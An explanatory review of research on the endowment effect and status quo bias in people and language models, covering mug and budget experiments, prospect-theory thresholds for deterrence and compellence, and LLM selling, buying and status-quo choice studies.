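# Endowment effects and status quo bias in AI agents facing demands

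## What the two biases are and what they predict about demands

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one already holds it. Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the current state of affairs. Economists and psychologists have studied both in people since the 1980s. Both matter when one party demands something of another. Someone who overvalues what they hold will ask a lot in return for it, and may refuse to give it up under a threat that would have deterred them from taking it in the first place. AI agents can also hold things, such as a budget, a password or control of a server, and people and other agents can bargain for those things or make threats to get them.

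The usual explanation of both biases comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. As Zamir (2012) summarises it, the theory holds that people see outcomes as gains and losses relative to a baseline, called the reference point, and that the value curve is normally steeper for losses than for gains. This extra steepness is loss aversion, and λ is the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains. At λ = 2 a loss of 10 counts as much as a gain of 20, and at λ = 1 there is no loss aversion. On the older view of rational choice, people rank options by the final state each would bring about, not by gains and losses. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

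Both biases follow from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The owner of a mug treats selling it as a loss, while a buyer treats getting it as a gain, so the lowest price the owner would accept (willingness to accept, or WTA) exceeds the highest price the buyer would pay (willingness to pay, or WTP). Likewise, the drawbacks of leaving the current arrangement count as losses and the advantages only as gains, which would explain why William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1988 that people favour an option more when it is labelled the status quo.

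It is less obvious whether an AI agent has a reference point. A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and writes out its next action. Its network is trained largely on human text, so it could pick up human habits of valuation from that text or from later training. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If that reward depends only on the state of the world, there is no obvious place for a reference point.

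### The experiments with mugs and chocolate

The simplest test is to offer people a swap. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug and, after a short questionnaire, offered each a large bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange. Of these students, 89% kept the mug. Another 87 students received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and 90% kept the chocolate. Among 55 students who started with neither and simply chose, 56% took the mug. Students only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper to swap, so effort can hardly explain the result. In a further test with money, students who already had chocolate valued it at $1.83 on average, while students who had been given dollars instead valued it at $0.90.

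The other standard test compares buying and selling prices. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran markets in which a random half of the participants owned a good and the other half could buy it. If owning a good doesn't change how much people value it, about half the goods should change hands. The experimenters began with tokens, each worth a fixed sum of cash to its holder, and in the first experiment these traded as often as theory predicted. When they used mugs under the same rules, only a fifth of the predicted trades took place. Participants might have been shading their prices to influence the market, so the experimenters also drew the price at random, which makes an honest answer the best one. The median seller still asked $5.75, while the median buyer offered $2.25.

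In the variation most relevant here, Kahneman and his co-authors added a group of "choosers", who owned no mug and decided at each possible price whether to receive the mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers both went home with either a mug or money, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The median buyer valued it at $2.87. Nearly all of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore comes from reluctance to give up the mug rather than reluctance to spend money.

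The same authors also had students bargain in pairs. Of 35 pairs, 29 agreed on the sale of a ticket worth $3 to its holder and $5 to the partner. The pairs then bargained over a chocolate bar that one of them had won in a game. Only 7 bars changed hands, compared with the 17.5 expected under random allocation. If talks failed, each side kept what it had, so those holdings were the disagreement point of the bargain. Knetsch suggested that the common dislike of making concessions in negotiations may well have the same source.

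Much of what an AI agent holds resembles the tokens. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to exchange, so an agent with credits that it can only spend might show no effect even if it valued things exactly as people do. But it is unclear which goods this exception covers. In *The endowment effect with different possession times and types of items*, Colucci, Franco and Valori (2024) found the effect for an Amazon gift card as well as for a mug and a Spotify subscription. Their participants only imagined owning these things, which is roughly the position of a language model whose prompt describes it as an owner.

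Some researchers dispute that these results reveal a preference. Zeiler, in *What explains observed reluctance to trade?*, separates the valuation gap (WTA above WTP) from exchange asymmetry (reluctance to swap one good for another), and both have been challenged. On the valuation gap, Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, suspected that participants misunderstood the pricing procedure. With anonymity, incentives for honest answers and extensive practice, they observed no gap for mugs, and they could bring it back by returning to the older procedures. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper, *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, objected that buyers in the no-gap version had also handled mugs before naming a price, which might have made them feel like owners. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a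 reassessment with the same title as the 2005 paper, confirmed the result for mugs but found that the gap persists for lotteries under identical procedures. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied by defending the finding for ordinary goods, but Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, reported that they failed to replicate it. On exchange asymmetry, John List reported in 2003 that the most experienced dealers in a working market do not show it. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, conjectured that experience mainly removes uncertainty about trading itself. The gap is therefore easy to produce but is weak evidence of loss aversion on its own, including when it appears in an AI system's answers to the same questions.

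### Deterrence and compellence

A demand backed by a threat can be meant to deter the target from doing something it has not done, or to compel it to act, for example by handing over something it holds. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the term "compellence" for the second kind in 1966. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) distinguishes both deterrence and compellence from brute force, where the stronger party takes what it wants and the target has no decision to make. Ordering the target to stop something it is already doing, such as occupying an island or holding prisoners, counts as compellence (Schelling, 1966, *The Art of Commitment*).

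Strategists have long believed that compellence is harder than deterrence. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35% of the time. A comparable figure for deterrence is hard to find, because when a threatened party does nothing, nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason. According to Schaub (2004), in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, expected-utility theory gives no reason to expect a difference unless some outside factor systematically favours deterrence, while prospect theory gives a reason without relying on such a factor.

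### Where the thresholds fall

Suppose a thing is worth x to the target, and the threatening party will, with probability p, impose a punishment that does the target harm c. The expected punishment is pc. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives the standard rule that a threat deters when the probability of punishment times its harm exceeds the benefit of the forbidden act times the chance that the act succeeds. If success is certain, the target holds back when x < pc.

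An agent without a reference point applies the same rule to compellence. A target that could take the thing compares x − pc (take it and risk punishment) with 0 (leave it). A target that already has the thing compares x − pc (keep it and risk punishment) with 0 (hand it over). The two final states are the same in both cases, so if x = 10, the agent gives way in both once pc exceeds 10.

Now suppose the agent weighs losses by λ and its reference point is whatever it currently has. Under deterrence, taking the thing is a gain of x with an expected loss of pc, worth x − λpc, so the agent refrains when x < λpc. Under compellence, surrender is worth −λx and defiance is worth −λpc. Both are losses, so λ cancels and the agent surrenders when x < pc, as before. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that λ is 2.25 in people. With that value and x = 10, deterrence needs an expected punishment above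 4.44, and compellence needs one above 10.

Loss aversion of this plain sort makes an agent easier to deter, but no harder to compel, than an agent without it. The gap between the thresholds appears because the threshold for deterrence falls.

Another part of prospect theory can push the compellence threshold above 10. Each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, so people facing losses tend to prefer a chance of a large loss to a smaller, certain one. A target that defies a threat is taking such a gamble, because the threat may be empty, whereas surrender is a certain loss. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a loss counts in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.88. Surrendering 10 then weighs 7.59 (λ cancels as before). An even chance of losing 20 has the same expected loss of 10 but weighs only 6.98, so the target defies the threat. The punishment has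 to reach about 22, an expected loss of 11, before the target gives way. For very unlikely punishments, the theory also includes an opposite effect, because people tend to overweight small probabilities.

The figure of 4.44 assumes that the target counts the prize and the punishment separately. A target that subtracts one from the other, so that a punishment of 14 after a gain of 10 counts as a loss of 4, is harder to deter, and at p = 0.5 the threshold rises to 7.22. The figure also assumes that the reference point is the status quo. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* also considers reference points based on power, on equity, or on an extreme claim to everything at stake. A target that already regards the thing as its own counts forgoing it as a loss, and the threshold for deterrence is then 10, the same as for compellence. In people, at least, merely expecting to own something doesn't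 seem to be enough to produce the ordinary endowment effect. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) varied only how likely participants were to end up with a mug or a pen, and found no evidence that expectations alone reproduce any of Knetsch's result.

The endowment effect also doesn't have to come from loss aversion. Colucci and colleagues cite experiments that separated owning from selling and traced the effect mainly to ownership. Suppose ownership multiplies a thing's value by 2.25 but doesn't change the weight of the punishment. Deterrence then needs a punishment of 10, and compellence needs one of 22.5. Status quo bias can also work by itself, as a fixed preference for leaving things as they are. If that preference is worth 2, it helps the threatening party under deterrence and hinders it under compellence.

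| Target, with x = 10 | Deterrence needs pc above | Compellence needs pc above |
|---|---|---|
| No reference point | 10 | 10 |
| Loss aversion, λ = 2.25 | 4.44 | 10 |
| The same, with risk-seeking over losses, p = 0.5 | 4.37 | 10.99 |
| Ownership multiplies value by 2.25 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Fixed preference of 2 for the status quo | 8 | 12 |

Every biased agent in the table yields to a smaller threat when told not to take a thing than when told to hand it over, but the size of the threats needed differs between agents. Plain loss aversion and the ownership account give the same ratio between the two thresholds, 2.25. To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter would also have to learn what the thing is worth to an agent that does not yet hold it, as Kahneman and his co-authors did with their choosers. Schaub reports that experimental findings suggest deterrence takes less effort than expected-utility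 theory implies and compellence takes more. Plain loss aversion predicts only the first of these results; risk-seeking over losses would predict the second.

A target can also refuse to hand something over for reasons that involve no bias. Schelling pointed out that a compellent threat needs a deadline and a believable assurance that the demands will stop once the target complies, and that it often leaves unclear how much the target must give up. Even a target with no reference point would sensibly refuse if it expected a second demand to follow the first. Complying can also make the target look weak. A party that withdraws under pressure appears to have submitted, which may hurt it later, whereas a party that never advanced can say it had no plan to.

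A clean test on an AI agent would therefore hold constant the value of the thing, the size and credibility of the punishment, and the assurance that follows compliance. It would vary only whether the agent already holds the thing when the threat arrives. No such experiment seems to exist yet. Existing experiments on AI agents vary what the agent holds or what another party demands of it, and the price experiments are the closest to the original mug experiments.

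## Selling and buying prices stated by language models

A researcher can ask a language model for its selling price for a mug in one conversation and its buying price for the same mug in another. If models show the endowment effect seen in people, the selling price should be higher. The results so far are mixed, and in the most detailed test the models asked less to sell an item than they would pay to buy it.

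### Early tests with coins and company assets

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, did not ask for prices because GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) tended to give evasive answers to questions about money. They asked it to answer as a coin collector who found an extremely rare coin two years ago and has just found the only other one ever minted. A museum asks for one of the two identical coins, and the collector agrees. GPT-3.5 kept the older find in 37 of 40 separate chats, as did 34 of 40 people who answered the same question.

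GPT-3.5 and the people also gave similar reasons. GPT-3.5 most often mentioned the older coin's sentimental value, and 22 of the 40 people mentioned attachment, nostalgia or a feeling of connection. In three chats GPT-3.5 cited the older coin's historical significance as a reason to keep it, and in three others as a reason to give it to the museum.

The collector already owns both coins when the museum asks, so this test compares long ownership with short ownership and has no group that owns nothing. Because the coins are identical, the collector loses nothing by keeping the one owned longer, and even slight sentiment would decide the choice. GPT-3.5 was also describing a collector, so it may have correctly predicted what a collector would do. That would be weak evidence of what the model would demand for something it held itself.

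The first large comparison of selling and buying prices came a year later. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 test cases for each bias. Every case put the model in the role of a manager in one of 200 business situations. For the endowment effect, the model owned an asset in one version and stated the least it would accept for it. In the other version it did not own the asset and stated the most it would pay. It answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and the score for each case was:

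score = (WTA − WTP) / the larger of the two

Scores range from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating an endowment effect and negative scores the reverse. The median selling and buying prices in the mug experiment with choosers would give a score of 0.60. GPT-4o scored 0.06, which corresponds to a selling price about 6% above the buying price.

The endowment effect ranked 27th of the 30 biases by average score across the models. Only the tests for status quo bias and the disposition effect (selling assets that have gained value while keeping those that have lost it) had strongly negative averages. A small average can still hide large differences between models. On loss aversion, for instance, their scores ranged from 0 to 0.73. The answer scale also used steps of 10 points, which were too coarse to show small gaps. Because the scale stopped at 100%, a model could ask twice its buying price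 only if that price was 50% or less.

### Asking less to sell than to buy

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, stayed closer to the original mug experiments. They described small items such as a plain white mug, a notebook, a pen and a travel umbrella. In the selling version, they told the model it had just received the item, brand new, and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the buying version, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would pay. The model had to answer with a single dollar price. They measured the effect as the mean selling price minus the mean buying price, over all items and prompts, so an ordinary endowment effect gives a positive number.

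The average selling price stated by Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was $5.17, which was $2.72 less than its average buying price of $7.89. Selling prices were also lower than buying prices in the other models tested, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. This reversal of the endowment effect does not seem to depend on written reasoning, because Llama 3.1 does not reason in writing before it answers.

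The researchers suspected that the models took the selling question to imply a wish to get rid of the item, so they tried two other selling prompts on Qwen3-4B. The first said that the model had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it. The second said that the item was an unexpected gift and that somebody else had asked to buy it. The model's selling price was $3.84 with the first prompt and $4.13 with the second, both below the original $5.17. If an implied wish to get rid of the item had lowered the original price, the second prompt should have raised it.

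Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotions change the gap. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues reported in 2004 that, in people, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, often by enough to reverse the endowment effect, while disgust lowers both prices. Tak and colleagues induced the emotions either by prompting the model to act as someone with the emotion or by adding a vector representing the emotion to the network's internal activations.

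| Qwen3-4B, mean price in dollars | Sell | Buy | Gap | Sell, wants to be rid of it | Sell, gift with a willing buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 5.17 | 7.89 | −2.72 | 3.84 | 4.13 |
| Sadness, by prompt | 4.45 | 7.44 | −2.99 | 3.75 | 4.59 |
| Disgust, by prompt | 3.18 | 4.82 | −1.64 | 2.53 | 3.97 |
| Sadness, by internal vector | 5.21 | 9.95 | −4.74 | 5.23 | 3.97 |
| Disgust, by internal vector | 4.12 | 10.14 | −6.02 | 3.28 | 3.48 |

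The gap between selling and buying prices stayed negative throughout. Only disgust induced by prompt changed both prices the way it does in people. Disgust induced by the internal vector raised the buying price by more than $2, whereas in people disgust lowers it. The paper's text states that the selling price was higher with the gift wording than with the unloading wording across conditions, but it was lower when the internal vector induced sadness ($3.97 against $5.23).

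### A swap with a simulated villager

Knetsch's method of offering a swap has rarely been tried on language models. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) built "synthetic cultural agents", language models that answer as typical members of a small-scale society, using a profile compiled from web pages. One agent represented the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, and named palm pith and guava as foods it enjoyed. The researchers showed it pictures of both, gave it one and offered to exchange it for the other, but the agent refused.

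They present this one conversation as a demonstration of their method, whereas they repeated each task in their other games 100 times per society. The main text and the appendix also disagree about which of the two foods the agent held. Even if they agreed, one refusal could simply mean that the agent preferred the food it had. Knetsch ruled this out by starting some students with the mug and others with the chocolate. A useful version of the Aché test would likewise need two groups, one starting with each food, and many conversations in each.

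### Why the gap might be reversed

Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them default to fair prices, which would lower their selling prices. But fairness alone doesn't explain a reversed gap, because a model that always quoted the fair price for a mug would give the same price as buyer and seller. A model that would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89 favours the other party in both roles. Helpfulness training could plausibly have that effect, but they offer the idea only as a possible explanation. Comparing the prices a model gives before and after that training would test it directly.

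Low prices can also look more generous than they are. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Some models made large offers that looked altruistic, but their reasoning was about the risk of rejection. A model may likewise name a low selling price to secure a sale, even when asked for the lowest price it would accept.

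A simpler possibility is that the models report market prices. A model has no use for a mug, but its training text contains many prices. It could give roughly the shop price when asked what it would pay for a new mug, and roughly the resale price, which is usually lower, when asked what it would accept for a mug it has been given. The gap would then be negative even though ownership had no effect on value. A reasoning trace that Tak and colleagues print from another task suggests that such answers may involve little personal valuation. Given a choice between $20 and $30, the model wrote that as an AI it had no preferences and could not receive money, then tried to work out which answer the user expected.

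Auctions offer a partial check, because the experimenter can tell each bidder what the item is worth to it. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid one's true value. On items worth up to $49, all four models bid too little on average, by between $0.50 (Claude) and $5.30 (Gemma 3). These buyers did not overpay when told an item's value, which fits the market-price explanation. They may also have copied the habit of bidding low from ordinary auctions, where it makes sense.

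The reversal may owe more to high buying prices than to low selling prices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose hotel rooms for a user, and calculated from the choices how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were generally higher than in an earlier study of human guests. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, often picked whichever room came first or seemed to prefer higher prices, so the researchers did not calculate valuations for them. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested are about as small. The reasoning models in Tak and colleagues' study did make fairly consistent choices in separate tests of rationality, but their prices for mugs may still not be meaningful.

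Memory of the published experiments is unlikely to explain this result, because a model that recognised the classic mug experiment and repeated the textbook finding would ask more as a seller. Memory is a more serious concern when a model shows the human pattern, which is partly why Suri and colleagues wrote new scenarios. One of the researchers had posted on social media about ChatGPT's error on a famous probability puzzle, and the next day ChatGPT no longer made the error.

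The lack of real ownership can't explain the direction of the gap either. If telling a model that it owns a mug has no effect on how it values the mug, the two prices should be equal. Imagined ownership was also enough to cause the effect in the people Colucci and colleagues studied. Holdings do affect language models in some richer settings. In the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents were more inclined to sell an asset when its price had risen above what they had paid, even after the analysis controlled for their own price forecasts. This pattern, called the disposition effect, suggests that the purchase price served as a kind of reference point, though the study did not compare owners with non-owners. The models in the 2024 benchmark showed a strong tendency in the opposite direction, so the result may not carry over to other models or tasks.

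According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Anthropic ran a market in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. The employees owned the goods, and Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price. The asking prices therefore started from human valuations, which could already reflect the employees' own endowment effect.

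### Prices from newer models

No published experiment seems to have asked a model released in 2026 for both a selling price and a buying price for the same item. The closest evidence suggests that such prices would depend heavily on how the question is asked. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but to put a higher selling price on the riskier one, so the gamble they appeared to prefer depended on whether they were asked to choose or to name a price.

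Buying decisions are just as easy to influence. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. An added sentence presented the purchase either as a pleasure or as a practical errand. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the sentence suggested pleasure. Calling the purchase a treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest. Having the models reason in writing did not reliably reduce these effects and sometimes increased them.

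Models also differ greatly in what they will accept. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money six models would accept in return for various inconveniences. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5. GPT-4o did not accept until almost €150, and Mixtral refused any amount. Because models differ this much, the reversed gap in four mostly small models is a poor guide to what a current frontier model would do.

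### What a reversed gap would mean under a demand

If Qwen3-4B's two prices did reflect what the item is worth to it with and without ownership, it would value an item it holds at about 66% of what it would pay to get it. Someone could buy a mug from it for $5.17, sell it back for $7.89 and repeat the trade, earning $2.72 each time.

Such an agent would also be easier to compel than to deter. If a thing is worth 10 to the agent when the agent doesn't have it, deterring the agent from taking it would require an expected punishment above 10. Once the agent had it, an expected punishment above about 6.6 would make the agent hand it over. Every biased agent in the earlier table of thresholds was easier to deter than to compel.

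An agent that underweights losses could show the same price gap. If the loss weight λ were 0.66 and applied to the item but not to the money, compellence would still need an expected punishment of 10, because λ cancels, and deterrence would need about 15. In the paper's gambling tests, however, λ was close to 1 for the Qwen3 models, which is evidence against this explanation. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that the endowment effect and loss aversion for risk are decoupled in people, too. A reversed price gap is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would weigh a threatened loss.

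Tak and colleagues also did not test choosers, who neither own the item nor pay for it. If Qwen3-4B as a chooser valued the items at $5.17, its selling price, then owning them would make no difference to their value, and the whole gap would come from inflated buying prices. Deterrence and compellence would then need the same expected punishment. If it valued them at $7.89, its buying price, then owning them would lower their value to the model.

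A sale also differs from a demand because the seller receives money and nothing in the prompt suggests that the buyer means harm. If helpfulness training causes the low selling price, a model might still refuse someone who threatens it, since that training isn't meant to make it help extortionists. If the model is quoting resale prices, its answers don't show how it would respond to a threat. The things agents hold, such as a password or control of a server, often have no retail price, and an agent usually holds them for somebody else, so a model that would sell a mug for $5 might still guard its user's password.

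## Choosing a budget when one option is labelled the status quo

In a test of status quo bias, a model chooses from a list in which one option leaves things as they are, rather than naming a number as it does for a price question. In several experiments, language models favour that option, as people do, but Malberg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, on average, in the 20 models they tested.

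### The original budget question

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked how the National Highway Safety Commission should divide its research money between making cars safer and making highways safer. The four options put 70%, 60%, 50% or 30% of the money into car safety. A neutral version presented all four as new. In the other versions, one option was the current split, which the student could keep or change. Each student saw only one version and received no payment.

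In the neutral version, 5 of 28 students (18%) gave cars 70% of the budget. When that was the current split, 25 of 48 (52%) chose it, and when another split was current, 13 of 80 (16%) did. Across all versions with a status quo, 57 of 128 students (45%) kept the current split. If the label had no effect, about a quarter would have done so.

The status quo label helped unpopular options most. Pooling six questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option's share as the status quo is 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version. An option that 10% of people would choose in the neutral version therefore gains about 15 points from the label, and one that 80% would choose gains about 3.

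The status quo always came first in the list, so some students may have favoured it because it was the first option. This objection applies less to another question, in which students divided scarce water between a town and farmers after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that amount was 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, students gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 or 200,000 acre-feet, respectively.

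### The same question for simulated people

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put the budget question to five language models. They wrote twelve beliefs about the importance of car and highway safety and created 24 simulated people by giving each belief to a car owner and to someone without a car. Each simulated person chose among the four splits in four scenarios, each with a different split as the status quo, and answered every scenario several times. A human participant would notice that the status quo kept changing, but a model has no memory of its earlier answers unless the experimenter supplies it.

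The researchers analysed the 6,999 choices with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of how people choose from a list. It gives every option a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

score = a × (percentage for cars) + b × (1 for the status quo, 0 for any other option)

probability of an option = e^(its score) / the sum of e^(score) over all four options

The analysis finds the values of a and b that best fit the choices. If b is 0, the label makes no difference. For GPT-4, b was 0.931, so the label multiplied an option's odds against any one other option by e^0.931, or about 2.54. If the four options were otherwise equally attractive, the status quo would have a probability of 2.54 / (2.54 + 3), or 46%, instead of 25%.

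| Model | Label coefficient b | Probability of choosing the status quo, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.911 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.703 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 31% |
| No effect of the label | 0 | 25% |

All five models showed the bias, and four of them kept the current split at close to the students' rate of 45%. The order of the options is unlikely to explain this, because the current split comes second in the example that Horton and his co-authors print.

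GPT-4o's figure may be low because the label influenced the model less, or because the model followed the assigned beliefs more strictly. The analysis leaves those beliefs out, so a simulated person who always chose according to belief would count as unaffected by the label. Samuelson and Zeckhauser likewise found less bias in people with stronger preferences.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that replaced the status quo label with each option's distance from the current split. In this version, GPT-4 was about two-thirds as likely to choose a split 10 points away as the current one, and about a fifth as likely to choose one 40 points away. The version with the label fitted the choices slightly better. If distance counts, an agent might give way to demands in small steps, whereas if only the label counts, a small concession is as unattractive as a large one.

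### Budget choices in conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, moved the budget question into a chat. Their 1,100 participants first answered a chatbot's easy questions about a topic such as music, or worked through harder comparisons with details to memorise. The chatbot then gave each participant one decision. Those given the budget question chose whether cars should get 60% or 50% of the budget. After the easy chat, about half chose 60% when it was the current split, compared with 23% when neither option was labelled the status quo and 14% when 50% was the current split. The label also affected a choice between two teaching jobs, but not one between two investments. The harder chat didn't significantly change any of these results.

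Pilli and Nallur then gave GPT models each participant's demographic details and chat, and asked the models to answer as that participant. They measured the label's effect with Cohen's h, which gives the difference between two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14.

| Effect of the label after the easy chat (Cohen's h) | People | GPT-4.1, told it is a participant | GPT-4.1, told to be prone to biases |
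|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Teaching jobs | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |
| Investments | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 showed the bias in the same cases as people, but more strongly. In the jobs question, it almost always chose to stay at the current college. Unlike people, it was also affected by the earlier chat. Its budget effect fell from 1.50 to 0.89 after the harder chat, compared with a human effect of 0.79.

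By contrast, GPT-5 with the plain instruction reproduced none of the four effects that were significant in people (budget and jobs, each after an easy and a hard chat). A companion paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), compared seven models on these questions and on three about framing. With the plain instruction, GPT-4.1-mini was right about whether people showed a bias in 83% of cases, Qwen3 in 58%, Llama 4 in 42% and GPT-5 in 33%. So a newer model does not necessarily share the bias of an older one from the same company.

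The status quo always came first in these prompts, as it did for the students in 1988. Such details can strongly affect language models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. Position can't fully explain GPT-4.1's answers, though, because the status quo also came first in the investment question and had almost no effect there.

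### A benchmark with the opposite result

In the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, the average score for status quo bias was strongly negative, which means the models tended to move away from the current option. Poorly written test cases are one possible cause. GPT-4o filled in the details of each business situation. The researchers checked 300 cases by hand and found flaws in only 3, but only 10 of the 300 tested for status quo bias.

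The role they assigned may matter more, because their models answered as managers with a decision to make, and business writing about such decisions often ends in a change. Horton's simulated people and Pilli and Nallur's agents answered questions close to the published 1988 wording. If the models had learned the human answer along with that wording, new business situations would be less likely to produce that answer. Horton and his co-authors checked for memorisation in a different experiment, on price rises after a snowstorm, by translating and rewriting the question, but they report no such check for the budget question.

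### Inaction in moral dilemmas

Keeping the current budget also means doing nothing, so an apparent preference for the status quo may be a preference for inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked several models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to predict what people would do, and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did.

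In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found the same preference for inaction. They also found a separate tendency to answer "no" in every model except GPT-4o, but not in people. Rewording a question could therefore change a model's advice even when the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the patterns held across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

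A preference for inaction would work like the fixed preference for the status quo in the earlier table of thresholds, because an agent complies with a deterrent threat by doing nothing and with a compellent one by acting. The effect of a tendency to say "no" would depend on how the question was worded. An agent with this tendency would lean towards keeping a password if asked "Will you hand over the password?" and towards giving it up if asked "Will you go on refusing?" An experiment on threats would need both wordings to tell the two tendencies apart.

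### Attachment, inference or imitation

An agent may prefer the status quo out of attachment, meaning that it values an arrangement more because it is the current one. It may also be making an inference, taking the label as evidence that somebody chose the arrangement for good reasons. Or it may be imitating people by predicting what a person would answer.

In the budget question, it would be quite sensible to infer that the current split is a good one, because the prompt doesn't say how many lives each programme would save and a safety commission presumably had some reason for its choice. The previous commissioner's water allocation is evidence of the same kind. Samuelson and Zeckhauser came closer to ruling out such inference with a question about leasing aircraft. Students chose a small or large fleet for one year, then chose again for the next year with a new economic forecast and no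 cost of switching. Of the 23 students who began with a bad forecast, 43% chose the large fleet, compared with 57% of the 28 who faced the same forecast after a good year. The second group had made their earlier choice for good conditions, so it was no evidence about what to do in bad ones. But the groups were small, and the difference could easily be chance.

The model experiments did not test whether the status quo label still has an effect when the current split was set arbitrarily. This would be easy to test by stating in the prompt that a clerical error or a lottery had set the split. If the models favor the status quo because they infer that someone had a reason for choosing it, the label should then lose its effect. If they are attached to the status quo, the effect should survive. If they are imitating people, they should do whatever people do in the same situation, so the experimenter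 would also need a human group.

The evidence for imitation is better. Horton and his co-authors assigned their models human identities and treat them as stand-ins for people. Telling GPT-4.1 to be prone to biases produced a large effect even in the investment question, where people showed none. In the companion paper, GPT-4.1 matched 28% of participants' investment choices when it saw the question alone, and 62% when it also had demographic details and an instruction to answer as a participant. Playing a person can clearly change the answer, but GPT-4.1 seems to imitate people in general rather than the individual it is playing. When Pilli and Nallur replaced a participant's side of the chat with random text, GPT-4.1's predictions became only slightly less accurate.

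GPT-4.1 still showed some status quo bias when it was given only the question, with no identity to play. Pilli and Nallur think this suggests that the bias is a stable feature of the model's behaviour, but caution that the model may just be matching patterns from its training text, where similar questions are common. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. A model could therefore imitate people without being told to.

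Attachment has the least support. Nothing in the budget question belongs to the model or to the person it is playing. The jobs question comes closer because the simulated professor already has a post, and GPT-4.1 very strongly preferred staying. But moving across the country is costly, and the prompt doesn't say that anyone else would cover the cost. Training that penalises an agent for departing from its earlier behaviour could also make it keep to the default out of habit, whatever it infers or values.

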